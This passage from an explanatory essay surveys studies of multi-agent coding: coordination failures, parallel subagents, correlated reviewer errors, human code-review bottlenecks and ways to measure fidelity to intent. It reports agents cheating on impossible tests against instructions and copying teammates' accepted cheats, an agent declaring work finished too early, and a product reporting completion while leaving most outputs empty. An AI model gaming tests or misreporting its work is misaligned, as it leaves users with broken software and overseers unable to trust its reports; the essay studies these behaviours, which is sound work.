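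Agents can also share an error that isn't in any rulebook. Copies of one model often all misread a request in the same way, as Mehta found with bug reports. Sixty-four copies could then make the same wrong choice in hundreds of files, and no one could fix the cause by correcting a written rule.

### Two agents on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with two on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task asked for two compatible features that tended to need changes to the same or related code. Either one agent built both features, or two agents built one each in separate copies of the code and could message each other. The combined code had to pass the tests for both features.

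With GPT-5, one agent succeeded on 48% of the tasks and two agents on 28%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47% and 26%. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four, though part of that decline may be because each extra agent added another feature that had to work.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't raise their success rate. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely. The most common cause of failure, in 42% of them, was that one agent clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if the first agent's changes wouldn't be there.

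In the shop's software, one agent might write the function that looks up a customer's address while another writes the code that prints parcel labels. They agree not to edit each other's files. If the lookup returns the address as one line of text and the label code expects the street and town separately, the two changes will merge without a conflict, but the labels will be wrong.

The models in CooperBench are now old, but *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer ones. It used pairs of requests that two different people might make about the same code. Some pairs required changes to the same lines, although a combined solution existed. Others required a shared interface, the form in which one piece of code passes information to another. The table shows how often Claude Opus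 4.8 satisfied both requests in 85 pairs.

| How the agents worked | Requests competing for the same code | Requests needing a shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent with both requests, delegating each to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two in parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
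| Two in parallel, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two in parallel, able to exchange messages and knowing both requests | 56% | 83% |

Two agents did almost as well as one when both knew the two requests. The large losses occurred when each agent knew only its own request. Someone who commissions a whole project can usually avoid this, because that person or a lead agent knows everything the project is supposed to do. The 16% is also close to a worst case, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs of requests whose separate solutions fail when they are simply combined.

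Letting each agent test its own work didn't solve the problem. When each parallel agent could run the tests for its own request, the agents satisfied both requests in 38% of the competing pairs, compared with 98% for a single agent that could run all the tests.

Failures were easier to notice with some kinds of request than with others. When requests competed for the same code, agents often produced two halves that each passed its own tests but couldn't be combined, and nearly all of these failures caused a merge conflict. When requests needed a shared interface, more than half the failures merged cleanly, but the halves used mismatched names or data formats, which only a test of the two together would catch.

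Having agents work in turn used about as many tokens as having them work in parallel and avoided much of the loss, but 64 agents can't all wait for one another. The second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's work. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the share of hand-offs with overwriting from 15% to 30%. Agents apparently treated another agent's code as a failed attempt at their own task.

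An agent that works after another agent also inherits that agent's mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real projects, starting a new conversation for each request. Requests that started from code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

### Cursor's browser

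Cursor, which makes a coding tool, met these problems on a larger scale when it had several hundred agents at a time build a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how he first gave all the agents equal standing. They shared a file that listed which agent was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents did about as much work as one to three.

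Removing the locks reduced the waiting but not the confusion. Agents also chose small, safe changes to avoid conflicts, and none took responsibility for the hard parts or for the browser as a whole.

Lin then tried putting one agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks, reviewing and merging. The agent stopped at random, did the work itself and declared the job finished too early. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and has no information about the larger system. It then sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the task.

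Dividing the work between planners and workers gives some agent responsibility for every part of the request and gives workers a way to report deviations. But a worker that doesn't know what the browser is for can't tell that a task makes no sense. And if a planner misreads the request, every agent below it will build the wrong thing, just as they would if they followed a rulebook with a mistake in it.

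The system made up to 1,000 commits an hour and ran for a week without human help. To get that speed, Lin gave up two forms of quality control. An integrator agent had originally checked and merged all the work, but he removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. He also stopped requiring every commit to be correct, because under that rule a single typo could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote one another's changes, much as Carlini's sixteen agents had done with one kernel bug.

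Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady because other agents soon fixed what was broken, though he gives no figures. He recommends a final round of repairs before a release. This can work for errors that stop the program from compiling or make a test fail. Agents are much less likely to come across a silent deviation, because nothing draws their attention to it.

Lin also writes that the scale "amplifies everything, including suboptimal and unclear instructions". When he asked agents to implement web standards, they spent their time on features that hardly anyone uses. He had assumed they would make the browser reasonably fast, but he had to tell them to and enforce time limits. He had also asked for a browser built from scratch, but they used other people's libraries until later instructions listed the forbidden ones. A single agent might have made the same mistakes, but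 he would have lost less work each time.

### One agent against a lead agent with helpers

Cursor didn't compare its system with a single agent given the same budget. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) made this comparison on a smaller scale, with tasks that required building a whole program or library. The agent either worked alone or could divide the work among up to 20 subagents. The study scored the results with held-out tests.

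On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task typically differed by about 7 points by chance, which is more than subagents added. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better.

These results don't suggest that parallel work necessarily loses intent. The lead agent knew the whole specification and decided how to divide it, unlike most of the pairs in the other experiments.

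Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but much of the difference came from checking. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent passed 56.4% of the tests on 16 hard programs, and it tended to stop as soon as its own narrow checks passed. Subagents added 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. A one-sentence instruction to the single agent to try out the original program's whole interface before writing anything added 6.7 points and raised the cost by half. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 73.5% alone; subagents added only 2.8 points, and the instruction didn't help.

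Dividing the work also left gaps. In an extra trial, a lead agent built an interpreter for the programming language Lua. It wrote the core itself and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. The single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those tests depended on that record.

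Agents also broke code that other parts of the program relied on. While working on a compiler, a lead agent added an error check that rejected any text followed by a line break, which made every program that imported another file fail. It then ran 27 tests, but only on one-line programs. Single agents made this kind of mistake too, but teams broke their code more often, and more tests stopped passing when they did.

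### How cheating spreads

Agents that read one another's work can copy bad habits as well as good code. Vaid tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each problem came from ImpossibleBench and had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

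The jump from 7% to 94% probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because team members also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence without seeing a cheat, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 9% to 86%.

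Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. A likely reason is that the record still contained working code that passed a test no honest program could pass. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

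Vaid studied larger groups by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one agent in each network was set to cheat. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Neighbours working on a problem that invites cheating may cheat independently, which could explain some of the difference. But the share of cheaters also grew each round, from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

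When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents kept the same conversation from one problem to the next. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting new conversations may therefore prevent much of the cheating from spreading.

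Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. In small teams where one member had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite being warned. They also had almost no effect when written as a note in the shared record instead of sent as a message in the team chat.

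Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Claude models do not always resist bad examples better than OpenAI's. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents the work of a teammate that had learned to cheat in training. With one such teammate, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheats in more than half of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in about one in six and GPT-5.5 in fewer than one in a hundred.

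The two studies used different models and different kinds of cheat, so both may be right. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it doesn't know how, though this can't explain why Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. A team can't safely use either ranking to predict how its own mix of agents will behave.

### Whether reviewers make different mistakes

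Reviewers could offset all these losses if their mistakes were independent of the author's and of one another's. If each reviewer misses one faulty file in ten, about 1.4 of the 14.5 faulty files in the earlier example would get past the first reviewer. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would reduce that to about 0.14, so most projects of this size would have no faulty files left. But if the second reviewer misses the same files as the first, 1.4 will still get through.

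Engineers faced this question long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of a program that people at two universities wrote separately from the same specification.

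*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version of the program was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers hadn't copied one another, but some parts of a problem are easier to get wrong, and people with similar training tend to get them wrong in similar ways. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton which found that extra versions may improve reliability even when their failures aren't independent.

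Language models have the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) repeats the experiment with twelve models and 224 problems. Programs by different models varied more than programs by one model, but still failed the same tests far more often than chance would explain. Of the 280 chains in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, 16% were completed by all ten models on the first attempt, and another 16% by none. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group.

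Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI models that judge other models' work and found that they also tended to be wrong in the same places, even when they came from different companies.

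Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 programs, half of them correct and half containing a mistake that whoever wrote them had missed. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong programs. The other three were stricter but rejected about half of the correct ones. The mistakes were unusually hard to spot, since the code had already been submitted as finished, but people most need a reviewer to find mistakes like these.

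A different model can do the reviewing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of two models on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the code without running it and could rewrite it. The table shows how many of the final programs were correct.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
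| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own programs but made Claude's worse, turning 3 of Claude's failures into passes and 13 passes into failures. On these problems, the reviewer's skill mattered at least as much as whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the program.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found some benefit from using different models as reviewers. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh conversations found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the stronger of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

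Giving a reviewer different information may make it more independent than using a different model would. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself. Any number of models could read the shop's program and find nothing wrong with keeping the first record for each customer. Even a weak reviewer might notice the fault if it had one sentence saying that the owner wants the newest record.

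Running the program can provide such information too. Philipp's agent had swapped two values in its version of SSH, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to communicate with software other people had written. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a bare external message that a request had failed, followed by one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

To some extent, people and models miss different bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs from real projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half came to light later. The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, but it found 79.6% of those they had caught, so it was more likely to miss a bug if people had missed it too.

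## Whether human review can keep up

If the checks and the reviewing agents miss a mistake, a person can still catch it by reading the change before it merges. Some people think agents now write so much that this human review has become a formality. Others think people can still catch lost intent at this stage, though perhaps only if they are selective about what they read.

Nobody could have read the whole Bun port carefully in the time it took. In a 2006 study of code review at Cisco, SmartBear, a company that sells review software, advised reviewers to go no faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, a million lines would take

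1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000 hours

or 50 forty-hour weeks. To finish in 11 days, 23 people would have had to read for eight hours a day. When the agents were writing 1,300 lines a minute, they produced more than two and a half hours of reading every minute.

This is a rough estimate. Comparing a line of Rust with a nearly identical line of Zig takes less time than judging new code, but few people can concentrate on code for eight hours a day.

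Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents write code far faster than engineers at either level, but people still read at the same speed.

### More code without much more finished work

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for this bottleneck in ordinary companies. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. They cover how much code engineers wrote, what happened to it in review, and how many issues (tasks tracked in a program called Jira) the engineers resolved.

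Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. Suppose one firm's output rises from 100 to 140 after it adopts agents, while output at a similar firm without them rises from 100 to 110. Chen and Stratton would attribute 30 of the extra 40 to the agents.

The August 2026 version of the paper uses data up to March. Chen and Stratton updated it on 14 November with data up to August, and *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new figures.

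| After a firm adopts agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

The November estimate of the rise in resolved issues is above 12%, which was the upper limit of the plausible range in the August version. Better agents may explain the difference, though the set of firms also changed. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code did.

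In the August version, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average. They were testing whether firms had been resolving larger issues rather than more of them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a much wider gap. Quartz (2026) reports that in their study of more than 100,000 developers, the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues blame the gap on human bottlenecks. But an agent can write a long program where a short one would do, so some of those extra lines may never have been worth releasing.

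### Too much code or poorer drafts

Reviews may be slowing down because there are more changes to read, or because each change is worse when submitted. Hiring more reviewers would help with the volume but would do less about poor changes, which their authors need to improve before requesting review.

The volume explanation fits what one junior engineer told Chen and Stratton. Only one senior engineer on the project could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior's work about once a week. In the November figures, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer.

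Comments per change rose by 38.6%, which a longer queue doesn't explain. Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reports that the changes requested per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. It presents this as evidence that the drafts were worse.

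Both explanations are probably right. The larger number of pull requests may account for most of the extra work, and poorer drafts for much of the delay. Once a reviewer had started, the review took 58.5% longer. If reviewers had spent all of that time reading, their work would have more than doubled (1.357 × 1.585 ≈ 2.15). But Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on review rose by only 43.4%, not much more than the 35.7% rise in pull requests. So much of the extra time probably went on waiting for replies and corrections.

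Reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated changes caused outages, the company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code. A rule like that slows reviews down even if the drafts are as good as before. Some complaints may also just be about taste. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, calls "AI slop" the new "I didn't like it".

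In other data, pull requests did not stay the same size. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from the vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily had pull requests 154% larger and review times 91% longer. A larger change is harder to review even if each line is as good as before.

None of these studies randomly assigned firms to use agents. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long security and legal approval take, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. But a firm may also tighten its approval rules or reorganise its teams around the time it adopts agents, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of agents.

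The paper changed Woodruff's mind about how teams handle the extra code. A few days earlier, he had written that most teams approve it without really reading it. The paper's figures show slower reviews with more comments, and no significant change in bug reports per developer. He now thinks the queue forms because reviewers are catching mistakes and sending code back.

That seems plausible, but Woodruff adds that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are presumably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports doesn't measure outages. Somebody also has to notice a bug before reporting it. The shop could send parcels to old addresses for months before anyone connected the mistake with the clean-up program.

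### What reviewers understand

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of the 377 respondents in the US and Europe, 325 finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sponsored it, sells AI code review and stands to gain if people think their reviewers are overloaded.

Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. And 47%, probably including some of the same people, said their organisations have coding agents review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

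Of the respondents, 82% said developers at their organisations still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understood the intent of a change without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Understanding the intent wouldn't have helped a reviewer at the shop find the mistake, which was in a detail. The program was obviously supposed to remove duplicates.

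The survey measures opinions, and respondents' confidence may not match how well they understood a change. Many organisations couldn't check for a mismatch, because only 22% of respondents said theirs tracks the defects that reach production.

Pressure to increase output can also reduce human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review.

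This doesn't have to happen when a firm adopts agents. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of Chen and Stratton's firms have adopted AI review tools, but people still do most of the reviewing. The company's output target may explain the difference.

AI reviewers don't clearly help people keep up. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who had adopted AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume and pace of review, and respondents worried about relying on it too much. In LeadDev's survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This can catch false alarms but not problems the tool misses. None of these studies planted known mistakes in code to see whether people miss more of them when an AI has already approved the code.

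### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026), the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, continuous integration runs the required checks. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. An AI classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The merged change goes to Anthropic's employees first, then gradually to everyone else, and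 the team can quickly turn a feature off or reverse a change.

O'Reilly, the technical publisher, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that her team decided how much AI review to use by plotting the size of the review against the share of bugs it found, and chose the heaviest version.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that automated review can handle much more code without a larger share of it obviously breaking, though newer models and better tests may also have helped. The absolute number of reverts may still have risen. If pull requests exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

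Reverts are also a limited measure of intent, because a team reverts a change only after noticing a problem. Bun's placeholder would have counted as a success until someone ran out of room for filenames.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was probably true of most large programs before agents. It matters more whether somebody still understands each part. Wang accepts that review is also meant to spread that understanding through the team.

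The team also reports problems. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. This can happen because agents now do much of the follow-up work, and each correction gives the reviewer new code to criticise. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes an agent that takes a reviewer's findings and updates the pull request before the author returns. InfoQ also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and a control that the team says it doesn't have yet.

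The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. That seems right, since by then the problem may be the plan, and more bug reports won't show whether the change was a good idea.

### Replies from other programmers

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, admires the process but objects that every reviewer in it is Claude, so the votes may share a blind spot. His own projects add a review by another company's model. In five weeks of his logs, he found 51 cases where a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. It found a serious bug in 29 of them. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out.

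paddo calls these numbers a signal rather than a benchmark. The 51 reviews covered few separate changes, and a single pull request supplied 12 of the 29. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so Claude can't have missed all of those bugs. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, and somebody, in his case Claude, had to weed them out.

Other programmers disagree about how much code people should read. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) says he no longer reads code and that almost nobody else should, except on truly critical systems. He sets the task and its constraints, then questions an AI overseer about exceptions and judgement calls. In Doximity's *How I Stopped Dreading 9000-Line PRs and Remain the Engineer* (2026), the engineer Edward Anderson also leaves the reading to an agent, but he has it tell him what he would once have inferred from the code, so that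 he can keep a mental model of the program and decide what matters.

Anderson and Bronsdon both depend on what the agent mentions. If it doesn't mention that the program keeps the first record, Anderson will know no more about it than Bronsdon. He is still more likely to ask, because he is trying to understand how the program works.

### Where to spend scarce attention

The pressure to shorten reviews will probably grow. Woodruff, Chen and Stratton project that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. Five-year projections are very uncertain, but Woodruff worries about how managers will react to these. A firm can cut its approval times by making changes easier to understand or by approving more of them with little scrutiny, and a dashboard would show the same improvement in both cases.

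He suggests generating less code, capping the size of each change, and having authors review their own generated code before anyone else does. Figures from Anthropic's AI reviewer give some support for keeping changes small. InfoQ (2026) reports that the reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines, which is fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. The reviewer may miss more in large changes, though small changes may contain more mistakes per line.

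Splitting work into smaller changes doesn't reduce the total amount reviewers have to read, and it can hide problems that are visible only across several changes, as Basecamp's designers found. It also doesn't suit every job, which is why Sumner ported Bun all at once.

Sorting changes by risk reduces how much reviewers have to read. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner he would have an engineer who owns the area review changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces. Most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews that engineer's work until their record improves.

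Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 mistakes. A person has time to read 100 of the changes and notices half the mistakes in those. Reading 100 changes at random would catch about 5 mistakes. If a classifier could pick out 100 changes that contain 60 of the mistakes, reading those would catch 30.

The classifier has to be good, though, and mistakes about intent don't always look risky. Bun's placeholder, for example, was a plain number in a table of filenames. People also find this sorting hard. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer reading.

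Reading changes at random catches fewer mistakes, but it can reveal mistakes in the changes that the classifier labels safe. A team that sorts by risk could therefore set aside an hour or two a week for it.

An hour of review affects the most code when it is spent on rules and plans. At SmartBear's speed, someone could read Bun's 600-line rulebook in about 72 minutes, while reading the port would take 2,000 hours. One wrong rule could have spoiled hundreds of files. Anthropic similarly advises its customers to put the review policy in a file that agents follow and to have people judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. But reading the rulebook would not have revealed the placeholder, because no rule asked for it.

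No study seems to have compared how many mistakes each of these methods finds per hour of human attention. The best choice probably depends on what the reviewer knows. The shop owner would gain little from reading the code, and she might approve a plan that said "keep one record per email address" without questioning it. If an agent showed her ten of the records the program was about to delete, including Ana's from 2025, she could spot the mistake in less than a minute.

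## How to measure fidelity to intent

By looking at ten records, the shop owner could discover that the program keeps the wrong one, but not how many of her other wishes it ignores. Anyone deciding whether to release a large agent-written program needs some estimate of that number, and people usually quote a count of known faults.

### Why a count of faults isn't a rate

Eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions in Bun. The survival rate depends on what that number is divided by. Dividing by the 1,448 Zig files suggests that 98.7% of the port was faithful, if each regression came from a different file. Dividing by the 535,496 lines of Zig suggests 99.996%. Neither figure measures intent, because files and lines don't correspond to the things Sumner wanted Bun to do. The right denominator would be the number of those things, but no list of them exists, and two people writing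 one would divide it up differently, since "install packages" could count as one item or a thousand.

The 19 is uncertain too, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed, reported and traced to the port. The count tends to rise as more people use a program, even if the program stays the same, so a poor program with few users can have fewer reported faults than a good one with millions.

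### AgentSWE's definition of fidelity

Averaging over cases avoids the need for a complete list of wishes. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, took this approach in a benchmark where coding agents build or improve other agents. The product is a program that uses a language model to do one recurring job, such as translating scientific papers. The coding agent gets a written requirement and a few example cases. When it finishes, the researchers freeze its work and run it on cases it has never seen. They define fidelity as

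F(a; q) = V(a) × Eₓ E_y [μ(x, y)]

The symbols mean:

- q is the requirement, and a is the agent that the coding agent delivered.
- V(a) is the validity gate. It is 1 if the delivered agent starts, produces readable output and respects the limits on what the coding agent could change. Otherwise it is 0.
- x is one case, out of all those the requirement implies.
- y is the outcome of one run on that case, which can vary because the agent uses a language model.
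- μ(x, y) is how well that outcome satisfies the requirement, from 0 to 1.
- E means an average, taken first over the possible outcomes of each case and then over the cases.

Suppose the shop owner commissions an agent that tidies one customer's records at a time. She tests it twice on each of three customers whose records it hasn't seen.

| Unseen customer | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
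| Has moved house | 1 | 0.5 (right address, lost telephone number) | 0.75 |
| Has a separate gift address | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has only one record | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average satisfaction is (0.75 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.58. The agent starts and its output is readable, so V is 1 and its fidelity is 0.58. If the coding agent had also changed the shop's payment code, which she had told it not to touch, V and the fidelity would both be 0.

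The average score depends on how common each kind of customer is. If 70% of her customers with records to tidy have moved, 5% have a gift address and 25% have one record, the same agent scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.78. It still deletes every gift address, so she would need the score for each kind of customer as well as the average.

### What AgentSWE found

The benchmark has ten tasks that create an agent from nothing, ten that add features to an existing one, and five that try to raise an existing agent's score on a public benchmark. In the main comparison, five models worked through OpenAI's Codex. The best average fidelity was 19.1 out of 100 for creating agents and 31.6 for adding features. On the remaining tasks, no model closed more than 5% of the average gap between the starting score and a perfect one.

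For each of the first 20 tasks, the coding agent could see two cases, and the researchers held out six. In 11 of the runs that created an agent, the product scored at least 90 on the visible cases at the end of development. These products averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. Selecting the runs with the best visible scores makes this visible-minus-held-out gap look larger than usual. In a later trial that included all ten creation tasks and allowed more time per case, the averages were 70.3 on visible cases and 31.5 on held-out ones.

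In a trial with two of the tasks, showing the coding agents two cases raised average fidelity, but showing them four raised it no further. Average fidelity for the paper translator was 0 with no visible cases, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. For an agent that makes slide presentations, it was 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2.

Users would notice much of the lost fidelity at once. Of 270 held-out runs that the researchers traced on the creation tasks, 157 produced nothing valid, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. More worryingly, one of the products with added features passed every validity check and reported that it had finished, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every unseen case. A single fidelity score mixes these two kinds of failure, so it makes sense to report crashes separately.

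Wang and colleagues also had an AI model grade the code of the newly created agents without running it. When the weakest coding agent's work is excluded, the code of products with zero fidelity scored 44.2 on average, and the code of the others scored 45.8. These grades were therefore almost useless for telling whether a product worked.

Scores varied a lot between repeated builds. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol added the same feature to a tutoring agent three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The shop owner only needs to know about the program she received, but a company that wants to know how well its method works would have to have the same program built several times.

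None of the coding agents used a Claude or GPT-6 model, so newer systems may well do better. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the requirements, cases and scoring rules, which the researchers then revised, and an AI judge scored most of the work. The definition is also narrower than its name suggests, because the held-out cases test only what the written requirement asks for. Haing and colleagues' proposed intent violation rate also covers wishes that the requirement doesn't state, but only if somebody has written them down.

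### Mutation testing

A team can also measure how many faults its tests would miss. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 copies of a program, each with one planted fault, and the tests catch 870 of the faults. They miss the other 130, or 13%, and would miss about the same share of any other faults that are equally hard to catch.

The number of mistakes agents fixed because a test failed can be used to roughly estimate how many remain. A passing test suite isn't enough to estimate this, because agents have already fixed the mistakes it caught. If agents fixed 435 mistakes this way and the suite catches 87% of mistakes, they made about 435 ÷ 0.87 = 500, and about 65 remain.

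This works only if the planted faults resemble the agents' own mistakes, and they often don't. A mutation tool typically makes a small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least", altering a number or deleting a line. An agent may instead misread a sentence, build a consistent program around the misreading and write tests that match it. If the suite catches only 60% of the agents' real mistakes, the same 435 repairs imply 725 mistakes, of which 290 remain.

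Some planted changes are also harmless. For example, a tool may reverse the order of a list that the next line sorts anyway, so no test can catch the change. If 40 of the 130 survivors are harmless, the suite caught 870 of 960 real faults, or about 91%. Somebody has to inspect the survivors to count the harmless ones.

Inspecting the survivors is probably worth more than the percentage, because each real survivor points to behaviour that no test protects. Bun's placeholder changed a number from 2,048 to 64, which is the sort of change a mutation tool makes. If Sumner had run one on the Zig code before the port, it could have shown him that no test covered the limit on filenames. But he might have missed it among the other survivors. At one planted fault for every ten lines of Zig, the tool would have made about 53,500 copies, and if 13% survived, he would have had almost 7,000 to inspect.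 The tests would also have had to run on every copy.

Faults modelled on agents' past mistakes would give a more realistic score. For instance, a tool could move a necessary step into a line that only debug builds run, as happened in Bun. The score would still not cover kinds of mistake that agents haven't yet made or that nobody has discovered.

### Random audits

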